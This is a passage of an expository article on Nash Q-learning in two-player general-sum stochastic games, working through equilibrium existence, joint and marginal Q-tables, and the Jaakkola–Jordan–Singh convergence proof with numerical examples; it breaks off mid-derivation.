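# Nash Q-learning in two-player general-sum stochastic games: how convergence is proved and when the proofs hold

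## Stochastic games, Nash equilibrium and Q-learning

Nash Q-learning is a method of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error from the rewards it receives. It applies where two or more learners act in the same environment and may have different goals. Each learner keeps a table of estimated long-run rewards for every combination of actions and updates it after every round. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium, a pair of behaviours from which neither side gains by changing alone. In *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Hu and Wellman (2003) had each learner update its table on the assumption that both sides would play such an equilibrium from the next round on.

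The main theoretical question is whether the learners' Q-tables converge, and whether the policies derived from them form an equilibrium. For a single learner in an environment with fixed rules, the answer has been known to be yes since 1992. With two learners, it depends on what each observes and on the kind of game they play.

### The game

Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953 to model repeated interaction in which the players' actions change their circumstances. *Independent learning in stochastic games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2022) describes a two-player version with a finite set of states. In each state s, players 1 and 2 simultaneously choose actions a1 and a2, each from a finite set. Player 1 then receives the reward r1(s, a1, a2), player 2 receives r2(s, a1, a2), and the game moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a1, a2). Rewards and transition probabilities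 depend on the joint action (a1, a2), so neither player controls them alone. The model reduces to repeated play of a single game if there is only one state, and to a Markov decision process, the standard model of single-player reinforcement learning, if there is only one player.

Competition between firms for a market is a natural example of a stochastic game. Each period the firms play a game, and the game they face next period depends partly on their actions in this one and partly on chance. A sensible firm therefore weighs this period's profit against its future position.

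In a general-sum game, the two reward functions need not be related. Two special classes are much easier to analyse. In a zero-sum game r2 = −r1, so one player's gain is the other's loss, as in rock-paper-scissors. In an identical-interest game r1 = r2, and the only problem is coordination. The Prisoner's Dilemma belongs to neither class. In the version in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), both players receive −1 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect, while a lone defector receives 0 and the other player −5. A player receives more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both receive more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

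Play continues indefinitely, so future rewards are discounted to keep their total finite. A reward that arrives t rounds from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ satisfies 0 ≤ γ < 1. If no reward exceeds 1 and γ = 0.9, the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that play ends after any given round. The discount factor is part of the problem, and changing it can change which action is best. Albrecht and colleagues describe a planetary rover whose first move to the right yields +10 or −10 with equal probability. With γ = 0.95 the rover does best to go left, which is worth 4.1, and with γ = 0.5 it does best to go right, which is worth 0. The definitions below still work if players have different discount factors, but a single γ keeps the formulas short.

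A stationary policy gives, for each state, fixed probabilities of choosing each action. It takes no account of how the players reached that state or how long they have been playing. Write π1(a1 | s) and π2(a2 | s) for the two players' probabilities. Once both policies are fixed, the expected discounted reward of player i from state s onward, vi(s), satisfies

vi(s) = Σ π1(a1 | s) π2(a2 | s) [ ri(s, a1, a2) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a1, a2) vi(s′) ],

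where the outer sum runs over all joint actions and the inner sum over all next states. There is one such linear equation for each state. Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, showed that the system always has exactly one solution, so every pair of stationary policies has a definite value for each player in each state.

A small example game has three states (start, meeting and end) and γ = 0.5. At the start, each player either goes or stays. Player 1 receives 1.5 for staying and 0 for going, while player 2 receives 1 for going and 0 for staying. If both go, the game moves to the meeting; otherwise it moves to the end, where it stays and all rewards are zero. At the meeting, each player chooses left or right. If both choose left, player 1 receives 4 and player 2 receives 2. If both choose right, player 1 receives 2 and player 2 receives 4. If they choose differently,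 both receive 0. The game then moves to the end, whatever they chose.

Suppose both players go and then both choose left. At the meeting, the values are 4 for player 1 and 2 for player 2. At the start, player 1's value is 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 and player 2's is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.

### Nash equilibrium

A pair of stationary policies (π1, π2) is a Nash equilibrium if, from every state, neither player can raise its value by switching to another stationary policy while the other player's policy stays fixed. Allowing switches to policies that depend on the history of play would not change which pairs are equilibria. Against an opponent with a fixed stationary policy, a player faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and every discounted Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that is stationary.

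Fink proved that every finite discounted stochastic game with any number of players has at least one stationary Nash equilibrium, and Takahashi (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, proved an existence theorem at the same time. For two players, Fink's proof starts from any pair of policies and considers the best values each player could achieve if the other's policy never changed. The operation that computes these values is a contraction: it multiplies the largest entrywise difference between any two tables of values by at most a fixed factor below 1. It therefore has exactly one fixed point, which determines the set of best replies to the original pair. Fink then applies Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to the rule that maps a pair of policies to its best replies, and concludes that some pair is a best reply to itself. Unlike the contraction argument,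 Kakutani's theorem gives no procedure for finding such a pair and does not guarantee that there is only one.

There is often more than one equilibrium. In the example, the two players can both choose left at the meeting, both choose right, or play a mixed equilibrium in which player 1 chooses left with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 1/3. The mixed equilibrium is worth only 4/3 to each player. Each of the three leads to a different equilibrium of the whole game, as the stage games below show.

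### Q-learning for one player

Suppose player 2 has stopped learning and always goes, then always chooses left. Player 1 now has a single-player problem. Let q(s, a) stand for the expected discounted reward of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties these numbers together:

q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max q(s′, b),

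where the maximum runs over the actions b available in s′. At the meeting left is worth 4 to player 1 and right is worth 0. At the start going is worth 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 and staying is worth 1.5, so player 1 should go.

The equation has exactly one solution, and applying its right-hand side repeatedly converges to that solution from any first guess. This holds because the right-hand side, treated as an operation that turns any table q into a new table, is a contraction with factor γ < 1. That means that if two tables differ by at most d in every entry, the new tables differ by at most γd. The maximum in the equation cannot enlarge the gap. If the corresponding entries of two lists differ by at most d, every entry of one list is at most d above its counterpart in the other, and so at most d above the other list's maximum. The two maxima therefore differ by at most d. For instance, the lists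 (3, 1) and (2, 2.5) have entries that differ by up to 1.5 and maxima that differ by 0.5. Averaging over next states cannot enlarge the gap either, the rewards cancel when one new table is subtracted from the other, and multiplying by γ reduces the bound to γd.

Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a unique solution, and repeatedly applying the operation to any starting table approaches that solution. In the example, a table of zeros has a largest error of 4, which falls to 2 after one application and to 0 after a second.

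This calculation requires the rewards and transition probabilities. Q-learning does without them. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, the player changes one entry of its current table:

new q(s, a) = old q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max q(s′, b) − old q(s, a) ].

The step size α, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the update gives to the new sample. The sample r + γ max q(s′, b) estimates the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, using the next state that actually occurred instead of averaging over all possible next states.

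The example starts with a table of zeros and uses α = 0.5, and play returns to the start whenever it reaches the end. The table below follows player 1 through five rounds in which it always goes and always chooses left.

| Round | State and action | Reward | Largest entry in next state | Sample | Entry before | Entry after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start, go | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | meeting, left | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
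| 3 | start, go | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | meeting, left | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | start, go | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The reward of 4 affects the start's entry only through the meeting's entry, so its effect comes one visit later and is halved. If player 1 continues this way, the entries approach their correct values, 4 for the meeting and 2 for the start.

The entry for going might not keep rising towards its correct value of 2. Suppose that player 1 tries staying once after round 3. The entry for staying rises from 0 to 0.75, above the 0.5 then recorded for going. A player who always takes the action with the highest entry would now stay forever. The entry for staying would climb towards 1.5, and the entry for going would remain at 0.5. Every action in every state therefore has to be tried repeatedly.

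When rewards are random, the step size must also shrink as visits to an entry accumulate. If player 2 chose left at the meeting only three times in four, player 1's reward for left would be sometimes 4 and sometimes 0, with a mean of 3. With a constant α of 0.5, an entry at exactly 3 would move to 3.5 or 1.5 at the next visit, and such jumps would never die out. But if the step size shrinks too fast, the entry stops short of its target.

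In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) made these requirements exact. They proved that with bounded rewards the table converges to the correct one with probability 1, provided that the player tries every action in every state infinitely often and that, for each entry, the step sizes sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. A step size of 1/k at the k-th visit meets both step-size conditions, but a constant step size does not. The player can otherwise choose actions in any way, including at random. Watkins and Dayan's proof uses a construction that replays past rounds, whereas Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh derive the result from the contraction, using a general convergence theorem for noisy updates.

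### Joint Q-tables and stage games

With two players the reward of an action depends on what the other player does, so a natural table has an entry for every pair of actions. Take a Nash equilibrium of the stochastic game and let v1 and v2 be its values. The joint Q-table of player i at that equilibrium is

Qi(s, a1, a2) = ri(s, a1, a2) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a1, a2) vi(s′).

Each entry is player i's expected payoff if the players take a1 and a2 now and follow the equilibrium from the next round on. In each state, the two players' entries form a one-round game, called the stage game of that state. Fink's theorem can be stated in terms of these stage games. In every state, the equilibrium policies are a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, and the players' payoffs at that equilibrium, called their Nash values, are the v1 and v2 used to compute the tables. Conversely, if two tables are computed from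 the Nash values of equilibria chosen in their own stage games, those equilibria together form a stationary equilibrium of the whole game.

For the equilibrium in which the players choose left at the meeting, the stage game at the start is as follows, with player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 goes | Player 2 stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 goes** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 stays** | 1.5, 1 | 1.5, 0 |

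Player 2 does better by going, whatever player 1 does. Given that, player 1 goes too, because going is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.5. If player 1 considered only immediate rewards, it would stay, because going gives 0 and staying gives 1.5.

If the players instead choose right at the meeting, only the upper left entry changes, from 2, 2 to 1, 3. Player 2 still goes, but player 1 now stays, because staying is worth 1.5 and going only 1. The meeting never takes place, and player 2's value at the start falls from 2 to 1, even though player 2 would have received more at a meeting on the right. Player 1 also stays under the mixed equilibrium, where going is worth only 2/3. Choosing a different equilibrium in one state has changed player 1's best action in another, although the rewards and transition probabilities are the same.

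This complication does not arise in zero-sum games. A zero-sum stage game may have several equilibria, but they all give the players the same payoffs, so each table determines one value for each state. Shapley showed that this value, like the maximum, never changes by more than the largest change in the table. Replacing the maximum in the Bellman operation with the zero-sum value therefore gives another contraction, and repeating the operation leads to the equilibrium values. Ozdaglar and colleagues note that general-sum games have no counterpart of Shapley's iteration because their values are not unique. In the meeting, the same pair of tables can give player 1 a value of 4, 2 or 4/3, depending on the equilibrium chosen. A contraction would have to give the same values for the same tables, so the argument fails.

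### When both players learn

The single-player guarantee assumed that player 2 had stopped changing. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives the exact boundary: an independent learner faces a Markov decision process when the other players are stationary, but not when they are learning at the same time. Suppose player 2 has been choosing left at the meeting and then learns to choose right. For player 1, the value of going drops from 2 to 1, and the best first action changes from going to staying. The samples in player 1's table come from an environment that no longer exists, and as player 1 adjusts, the environment player 2 is learning from will change too. Watkins and Dayan's theorem covers neither player, because it requires average rewards and transition probabilities that depend only on the learner's own state and action.

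Suppose instead that both players keep an entry for each joint action. These entries have fixed average rewards and transition probabilities, whatever the other player is learning, but the term for the next state is still a problem. Q-learning uses the largest entry in that state, which makes sense when the learner alone decides what happens next. At the meeting, player 1's largest entry is 4, for both choosing left, and player 2's is also 4, for both choosing right. If each plans on its own maximum, player 1 values going at 2 and player 2 values it at 3. Both go, player 1 chooses left, player 2 chooses right, and both receive nothing at the meeting. Player 1 ends with 0, when staying would have given it 1.5.

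Replacing the maximum with the Nash value removes the wishful thinking, but the players must then use the same equilibrium, and neither can determine which one from their own table. They also can't wait until they have finished learning to choose. In *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Veloso (2000) point out that the equilibrium chosen in a state affects that state's value, which affects the equilibria of every state that leads to it, and that the number of equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of states. Ten separate states like the meeting, with three equilibria each, allow 59,049 combinations.

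## Choosing what each player observes and records

A player needs both players' payoffs to compute the Nash value of a stage game. It therefore keeps two joint Q-tables, its own and a copy of the other player's, and has to observe both actions and both rewards to fill them in. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) describes this as an indirect assumption of Nash Q-learning. The assumption often fails in practice. For example, a firm can usually see a competitor's prices but not its profits.

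Players who observe less can still learn, but they must record different information. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998) drew an early distinction between learners that ignore the other agents and learners that estimate both the values of joint actions and the other agents' strategies. The choice between the two affects how much data a player needs, how much it must compute each round, and what a convergence theorem would have to prove.

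### Two joint tables

Under full information, both players observe the same actions and rewards. If they also start with the same pair of tables and use the same step sizes, their copies stay identical. A rule they agree on in advance, such as "use the equilibrium that is best for player 1", then selects the same equilibrium for both, a benefit the other arrangements lack.

The drawback is that a new equilibrium must be computed in every round. The usual method for two players is the Lemke–Howson algorithm, which moves between candidate pairs of policies until it finds an equilibrium of a one-round game. Medhin, Papanicolaou and Zrida (2023), in *Partial-Information Q-Learning for General Two-Player Stochastic Games*, note that calling it repeatedly can be slow and that it may fail on degenerate games, roughly those with too many ties between payoffs.

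### One joint table and an estimate of the other player's policy

Player 1 can do without player 2's rewards if it predicts player 2's actions from past play. This is the idea of fictitious play, which Brown introduced in 1951 for one-round games that the same players repeat. Each player assumes that the other has a fixed policy, estimates that policy from the frequencies of past actions, and plays a best reply to the estimate. Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Fictitious Play in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, combine it with Q-learning by keeping a separate estimate for each state. When player 1 sees player 2 take action a2 in state s, it updates the estimated probability of every action b:

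new π̂2(b | s) = old π̂2(b | s) + α [ 1{b = a2} − old π̂2(b | s) ],

where 1{b = a2} equals 1 for the action that player 2 took and 0 for the others. With a step size of 1/k at the k-th visit, the estimate is simply the fraction of visits on which player 2 chose b. Player 1 then values its own action a1 at Σ π̂2(a2 | s) Q1(s, a1, a2), and the largest of these sums in the next state replaces the Nash value in the update of Q1.

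At the meeting in the example game, player 1's joint entries are 4 if both players choose left, 2 if both choose right and 0 otherwise. If player 2 has chosen left on four of ten visits, left is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 to player 1 and right is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Player 1 chooses left until the estimated probability that player 2 chooses left falls below 1/3.

With this arrangement, the joint entries at the meeting stay correct when player 2 changes its behaviour. Player 1 only has to revise its estimate of that behaviour, which it can do by watching player 2, whichever action player 1 takes. Albrecht and colleagues compared such learners with learners that record only their own actions, in a task where two agents collect items on a grid. Over fifty runs, the learners with joint entries needed about 500,000 steps on average to reach the best joint policy, and the others needed about 600,000.

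Fictitious play assumes that the other player's policy is fixed, which is false while both players are learning. If its estimates converge, their limit is an equilibrium. They do converge in zero-sum and identical-interest one-round games, but Shapley found a game in 1964 in which they do not, as Ozdaglar and colleagues note. So fictitious play has no general convergence guarantee, even with only one state.

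Medhin and colleagues also consider a player who cannot see the other's actions but knows the transition probabilities. Such a player can use the next state as a clue. Given a current estimate π̂2, the probability that player 2 took action a2 when the game moved from s to s′ is, by Bayes' rule,

π̂2(a2 | s) p(s′ | s, a1, a2) / Σ π̂2(b | s) p(s′ | s, a1, b),

where the sum runs over player 2's actions b. The expectation-maximisation algorithm, a standard way of estimating probabilities from incomplete data, computes this for every past visit to s, takes the average as the new estimate, and repeats. No repetition makes the observed data less likely.

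Suppose player 1 has visited the start ten times. Player 1 went on six visits, and the meeting followed on four of them, so player 2 must have gone on those four and stayed on the other two. On the other four visits player 1 stayed, and the game moved to the end whatever player 2 did. If the first guess is that player 2 goes half the time, the next is (4 + 0 + 4 × 0.5)/10 = 0.6, followed by 0.64 and 0.656. The sequence approaches 2/3, the share of the six informative visits on which player 2 went.

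At the meeting, the same method gives no information about player 2's choice, because the game always ends next, so the estimate stays at its first guess. The reward there would reveal the choice, but Medhin and colleagues assume for this method that a player's reward depends only on the state and its own action. Their learning rule is also inconsistent, since it records each sample under player 1's action alone but computes the next state's value as if the table had a column for each of player 2's actions. Medhin and colleagues think that filtering might help if only one player uses it, but doubt that play would reach an equilibrium if both did.

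### A marginal table

The simplest record has an entry q(s, a) for each state and each of the player's own actions. A player can maintain it under partial information, where it observes the state, its own action and its own reward. *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (2021) calls this setting *radically uncoupled*, and a player there may not even know that it has an opponent. Player 1 never explicitly averages over player 2's actions. The rewards it receives already reflect how often player 2 plays each action, and its updates average those rewards with weights set by the step sizes.

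"Partial information" here means that an action is unseen, while both players always know the state exactly. In a partially observable stochastic game, such as poker with its hidden cards, players instead receive incomplete or noisy observations of the state, and a good policy may have to depend on everything a player has observed so far.

Medhin and colleagues use a random test game with 10 states, 5 actions for player 1 and 7 for player 2, so each joint table has 10 × 5 × 7 = 350 entries. The three arrangements compare as follows.

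| Player 1 records | Player 1 observes, besides the state | Numbers stored | Value of the next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two joint tables | Both actions, both rewards | 700 | Nash value of the stage game |
| One joint table and a policy estimate | Both actions, own reward | 350 + 70 = 420 | Best reply to the estimate |
| Marginal table | Own action, own reward | 50 | Largest entry |

With 100 actions each, the first row would grow to 200,000 numbers and the last to 1,000. Table size matters because each round updates only one entry per table. With the original action counts, 4,000 rounds spread evenly would give each joint entry about 11 updates and each of player 1's marginal entries 80.

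The marginal table also takes less computation to use, since a player only has to choose the largest entry in its own table. Medhin and colleagues nevertheless report that their method ran little faster than Lemke–Howson on the random game, because their program solved four linear programs per iteration when comparing five or seven numbers would have been enough.

However, the entries go out of date when the other player changes strategy. If player 2 switches from left to right at the meeting, player 1 must choose right to discover that it is now worth 2.

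### The marginal equations

Medhin and colleagues write down what two marginal tables must satisfy if both players are to be content with them. Fix policies π1 and π2. Player 1's average reward and average transition probabilities are

r̄1(s, a1) = Σ π2(a2 | s) r1(s, a1, a2),

p̄1(s′ | s, a1) = Σ π2(a2 | s) p(s′ | s, a1, a2),

with sums over player 2's actions. Player 2's averages use π1 in the same way. The marginal equations require, for each player i,

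qi(s, a) = r̄i(s, a) + γ Σ p̄i(s′ | s, a) Σ πi(b | s′) qi(s′, b),

and also that πi is greedy for qi, so that it gives positive probability only to actions with the largest entry in each state. Given the second condition, the inner sum over b is just the largest entry in s′. The first condition is then the Bellman equation of the Markov decision process that player i faces when the other player's policy is fixed.

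The two players' equations have to hold at the same time, because each player's averages depend on the other's policy. A greedy policy may randomise, but only between tied actions, and the player's own table does not determine the probabilities. Those probabilities must make the other player's policy greedy too.

### Why every solution is an equilibrium

Medhin and colleagues prove that the policies in any solution of these equations form a Nash equilibrium of the full game, even though neither player sees the other's actions. A player who learned the other's policy would have no reason to change its own. The proof of their Proposition 3.1 follows, with two steps filled in.

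Take a solution q1, q2, π1, π2 and build the joint tables that belong to the two policies:

Qi(s, a1, a2) = ri(s, a1, a2) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a1, a2) vi(s′), where vi(s) = Σ π1(a1 | s) π2(a2 | s) Qi(s, a1, a2).

Like the Bellman operation, the right-hand side is a contraction, so there is exactly one such table for each player.

Now average player 1's joint table over player 2's policy, and let m1(s, a1) = Σ π2(a2 | s) Q1(s, a1, a2). Averaging both sides of the equation for Q1 gives

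m1(s, a1) = r̄1(s, a1) + γ Σ p̄1(s′ | s, a1) Σ π1(b | s′) m1(s′, b).

q1 also satisfies this equation. For fixed policies, the equation again defines a contraction with a single solution, so m1 = q1. Player 1's marginal table is therefore the joint table with player 2's action averaged out, and the same holds for player 2 with the roles exchanged.

The greedy condition means that, in every state, π1 maximises player 1's average of q1. That average is player 1's expected payoff against π2 in the stage game formed by Q1 and Q2, so π1 is a best reply to π2 in each stage game. Likewise, π2 is a best reply to π1. The two policies therefore form an equilibrium of each stage game, and the equilibrium payoffs are v1 and v2, the values used to build the tables.

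Medhin and colleagues stop here, because the tables now have the form that an equilibrium requires. We still need to show that player 1 cannot gain by changing its policy in many states and for many rounds. Let ρ be any other stationary policy. If player 1 follows ρ for one round and then returns to π1, it gets at most v1(s) from any state s, because π1 is a best reply in the stage game. If it follows ρ for two rounds, the rest of the plan after the first round is worth at most v1(s′), where s′ is the state it has reached. The whole plan is therefore worth no more than following ρ once and then returning to π1, which is at most v1(s). Repeating the argument gives the same bound for any number of rounds n. Play after round n changes the total by at most a constant times γ^n, which goes to zero as n grows, so following ρ forever is also worth at most v1(s). This one-step deviation argument,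 together with its counterpart for player 2, shows that the pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium.

Conversely, averaging the joint tables of any stationary equilibrium over the other player's policy gives a solution of the marginal equations. Fink proved that a stationary equilibrium always exists, so these equations always have a solution.

The meeting is a 2×2 game that we can use as a check. The end is worth 0, so the joint tables at the meeting contain only the rewards. The table below shows this check for five pairs of policies, each given by the two players' probabilities of choosing left.

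| Player 1, player 2 | q1: left, right | q2: left, right | Both greedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 2, 0 | Yes |
| 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 4 | Yes |
| 2/3, 1/3 | 4/3, 4/3 | 4/3, 4/3 | Yes |
| 1/2, 1/2 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | No |
| 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | No |

The three solutions are the three equilibria of the meeting. In the third row, player 1's expected reward against player 2's policy is 1/3 × 4 = 4/3 for left and 2/3 × 2 = 4/3 for right. Any mixture of the two also gives 4/3, so player 1 cannot gain by changing policy.

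The proof contradicts a warning by Medhin and colleagues in the same paper. They write that if players consider only pure policies, which choose one action with certainty in each state, the limit may leave a player able to gain by switching to a mixed policy. That cannot happen at a solution of the marginal equations, because the payoff of a mixed action is an average of the payoffs of pure actions and so never exceeds the largest of them. The problem with considering only pure policies is that a solution may not exist. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, one player can gain by switching whichever pure actions they choose.

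### States that do not affect the rewards

Medhin and colleagues also discuss games in which the rewards are the same in every state. They observe that learning in these games can lead to policies that depend on the state and are not equilibria of the one-round game with those rewards, and they call this spurious state dependence. Whether the policies can fail to be equilibria of the one-round game depends on the transitions.

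If actions do not affect which state comes next, each joint entry in state s is ri(a1, a2) plus a number that is the same for all actions. Adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs does not change its best replies, so the policies in each state are an equilibrium of the one-round game by Proposition 3.1. The policies can still differ between states. For example, if a light turned red or green at random before each meeting, the players could choose left on red and right on green.

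If actions do affect the next state, the state can record past behaviour. For example, the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier can be played with γ = 0.5 and two states that have identical rewards. The game begins in the good state, stays there as long as both players cooperate, and otherwise moves permanently to the bad state. Suppose both players cooperate in the good state and defect in the bad one. The bad state is then worth −3/(1 − 0.5) = −6 to each player, and the good state −1/(1 − 0.5) = −2. In the good state, a player's marginal entry is −2 for cooperating and 0 + 0.5 × (−6) = −3 for defecting. In the bad state, it is −6 for defecting and −5 + 0.5 × (−6) = −8 for cooperating. Both policies are greedy, so this is a solution and a Nash equilibrium of the stochastic game, although cooperation is not an equilibrium of the one-round game.

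So the state dependence here is not an artefact of learning, as Medhin and colleagues suggest. They add that a better-informed player might consider the outcome suboptimal. The player might do so when comparing it with a better equilibrium, but by Proposition 3.1 neither player can gain by deviating alone.

### Solutions and learning

Proposition 3.1 describes solutions of the marginal equations, but it does not show that players who start from arbitrary tables and learn by trial and error will reach one. In a solution, both policies are fixed and each table is correct for the other player's policy, whereas during learning the averages r̄i and p̄i change whenever the other player's policy changes.

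Even exact calculation can fail to find a solution. In the last row of the table, player 1 chooses left at the meeting and player 2 chooses right. If both compute their marginal entries exactly and switch to the greedy action at the same time, player 1 switches to right and player 2 to left. They miss each other again and keep switching forever, although the equations have three solutions. Q-learning changes its tables gradually and need not follow this cycle, but the proposition does not rule out that it will.

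The entries of the mixed solution are all 4/3, so tables converging to it would have to approach a tie. Near a tie, a greedy player still always plays the action with the larger entry, and which entry is larger may change from round to round. The tables could therefore converge while the players' behaviour did not, unless the players used smoothed best responses, which give every action some probability. Medhin and colleagues claim in a separate theorem that a Q-learning rule for the marginal tables reaches a solution in every finite two-player game, and that claim needs its own proof.

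## The convergence theorem of Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh

A convergence proof must handle two difficulties that do not arise when solving the marginal equations. Each update uses a single random sample, and most samples depend on other table entries that are still wrong. The standard tool is stochastic approximation, the theory of procedures that search for an unknown quantity by making ever smaller corrections based on noisy measurements. Robbins and Monro founded it in 1951.

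The simplest such procedure is averaging. In the earlier case where player 1's reward for left is 4 or 0, with a mean of 3, a step size of 1/k makes the entry the average of the first k rewards. By the strong law of large numbers, that average converges to 3. *Almost Sure Convergence of Nonlinear Stochastic Approximation* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) recovers this law as a special case of a theorem that also allows other step sizes.

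The entry for going at the start is harder, because each of its samples is half of the meeting's largest current entry, and the mean of the samples changes as that entry does. Classical proofs handle such cases by showing that a smooth measure of distance from the target, such as the Euclidean distance, shrinks on average. The Bellman operation, however, can increase the Euclidean distance. Suppose that, in a larger game with γ = 0.5, ten entries all lead to the meeting, and the table is correct except for an error of 1 in the meeting's largest entry. The Euclidean distance from the correct table is then 1. One application of the Bellman operation corrects the meeting's entry but makes the ten other entries wrong by 0.5 each. The largest single error halves, but the Euclidean distance rises to √(10 × 0.25) ≈ 1.58.

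Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, therefore proved a convergence theorem for the largest error. Tsitsiklis (1994) independently proved a very similar result in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*.

### The theorem

The theorem is about errors, not the table itself. Let x stand for one entry of the table, and let D(x) be its current value minus its correct value. In each round,

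new D(x) = (1 − α(x)) D(x) + α(x) F(x),

where F(x) is the sample minus the correct value, in other words the sample's own error. The step size α(x) is zero for every entry that the player does not update in that round. Write max |D| for the largest error in the table, ignoring signs. The theorem has four conditions:

1. The table has finitely many entries.
2. For every entry, the step sizes sum to infinity and their squares have a finite sum.
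3. For every entry, the expected value of F(x), given everything that has happened so far, is at most κ max |D| in size, where κ is a fixed number below 1.
4. For every entry, the variance of F(x), given everything that has happened so far, is at most C(1 + max |D|)², where C is a constant.

If all four hold, every D(x) converges to zero with probability 1.

The original, slightly more general statement allows D(x) and F(x) to have different step sizes, as long as the one for F(x) is no larger on average. It also allows each error to be divided by a fixed positive weight before the largest is taken, which helps with undiscounted problems that always end. Neither extension matters for the games considered here.

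Condition 3 allows some errors to grow. Suppose player 1's entry for going is correct, at 2, while its entry for left at the meeting is 0 instead of 4. The next sample for going is 0, and with a step size of 0.5 the entry falls to 1. This is consistent with condition 3, because the sample's error of 2 is half of the largest error in the table.

### Noise and drift

The proof splits each F(x) into its expected value given the past, written F̄(x), and the remainder F(x) − F̄(x), which is pure noise with a mean of zero. It then follows two processes side by side:

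new d(x) = (1 − α(x)) d(x) + α(x) F̄(x),

new w(x) = (1 − α(x)) w(x) + α(x) (F(x) − F̄(x)).

If d starts at the initial error and w starts at zero, then D = d + w in every round. Here d is the drift, which contains the systematic correction, and w is the accumulated noise.

Assume for now that the errors stay bounded. Condition 4 then keeps the variance of the noise below some constant V. Since the noise has a mean of zero whatever happened before, it is uncorrelated with the old w. For step sizes fixed in advance, the average of w² therefore satisfies

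new average ≤ (1 − α)² × old average + α²V.

The first term shrinks old noise, and the second adds new noise in proportion to α². If the step sizes shrink to zero but sum to infinity, the first effect outweighs the second and the average goes to zero. That alone does not prove that w converges in each run, because rare large jumps could keep happening. Jaakkola and colleagues rule this out with a 1956 theorem by Dvoretzky, and this step requires the squares of the step sizes to have a finite sum.

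### Shrinking bounds

A decreasing sequence of bounds controls the drift part d. Suppose that from some round onward no error exceeds B. By condition 3, the expected sample error F̄(x) is then at most κB. We restart the split at that round, setting d to the current error and w to zero. Each update multiplies the distance between the bound on d(x) and κB by 1 − α(x). Because the step sizes sum to infinity, the product of these factors goes to zero, so for any ε > 0, d(x) eventually stays below κB + ε.

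The restarted noise also dies out. Tsitsiklis shows that it is never larger than the original noise at the restart plus the original noise now, and both go to zero. So after enough rounds, every error is below a new ceiling only slightly higher than κB.

With κ = 0.5 and some room for noise, the new ceiling might be 0.6B. A ceiling of 4 would then fall to 2.4, 1.44 and 0.864 over the first three stages, and to about 0.024 after ten. The number of rounds in each stage depends on chance and on how often the player visits each entry, but every stage ends. The ceilings go to zero, so the errors do too. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) applies the same argument to a version of Q-learning for reaching a goal, with ceilings that fall by a fixed factor at each stage.

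### Why the errors stay bounded

The argument so far is circular because Dvoretzky's theorem needs bounded errors, but a large error permits large noise, which could make the errors larger still. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh remove this circularity with a scaling lemma.

Suppose the process is proportional, so that doubling every error now would double every later error. Now suppose that whenever the largest error exceeds 100, we divide all the errors by the factor that brings the largest back to 100. Each rescaling changes the rest of the run only by a constant factor. The rescaled run is bounded, so by the argument above it converges to zero. After some round its errors therefore never reach 100 again, so there are only finitely many rescalings. If there are three, and each halves the errors, the original errors are eventually eight times the rescaled ones, so they also converge to zero.

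The noise in Q-learning is not quite proportional to the errors in the table, because the randomness in the rewards does not grow with those errors. The proof therefore splits the noise again, into a piece that scales with the errors and a piece with bounded variance. Dvoretzky's theorem applies directly to the second piece.

The memo covers this step in a few lines. Tsitsiklis gives a longer argument that is easier to check. He supposes that the errors grow without limit and divides the noise by a running bound G, which rises only when the errors exceed (1 + ε)G for a small fixed ε. The rescaled noise has bounded variance, so from some round onward its accumulated effect stays below ε. As long as the errors are at most (1 + ε)G, the expected samples are at most G, because the contraction more than offsets the factor 1 + ε. Mixing an old error with such a sample cannot push the error beyond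 (1 + ε)G, so G never rises again, which contradicts the assumption.

### Q-learning, condition by condition

Let player 2's policy be fixed, and let q\* be player 1's correct table, the only solution of the Bellman equation. Subtracting q\*(s, a) from both sides of the Q-learning update gives the theorem's process, with

D(s, a) = q(s, a) − q\*(s, a) and F(s, a) = r + γ max q(s′, b) − q\*(s, a).

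Condition 1 holds because there are finitely many states and actions. Condition 2 holds under Watkins and Dayan's requirements for visits and step sizes.

For condition 3, take the expected value of F(s, a) and replace q\*(s, a) by the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. The average reward cancels, leaving

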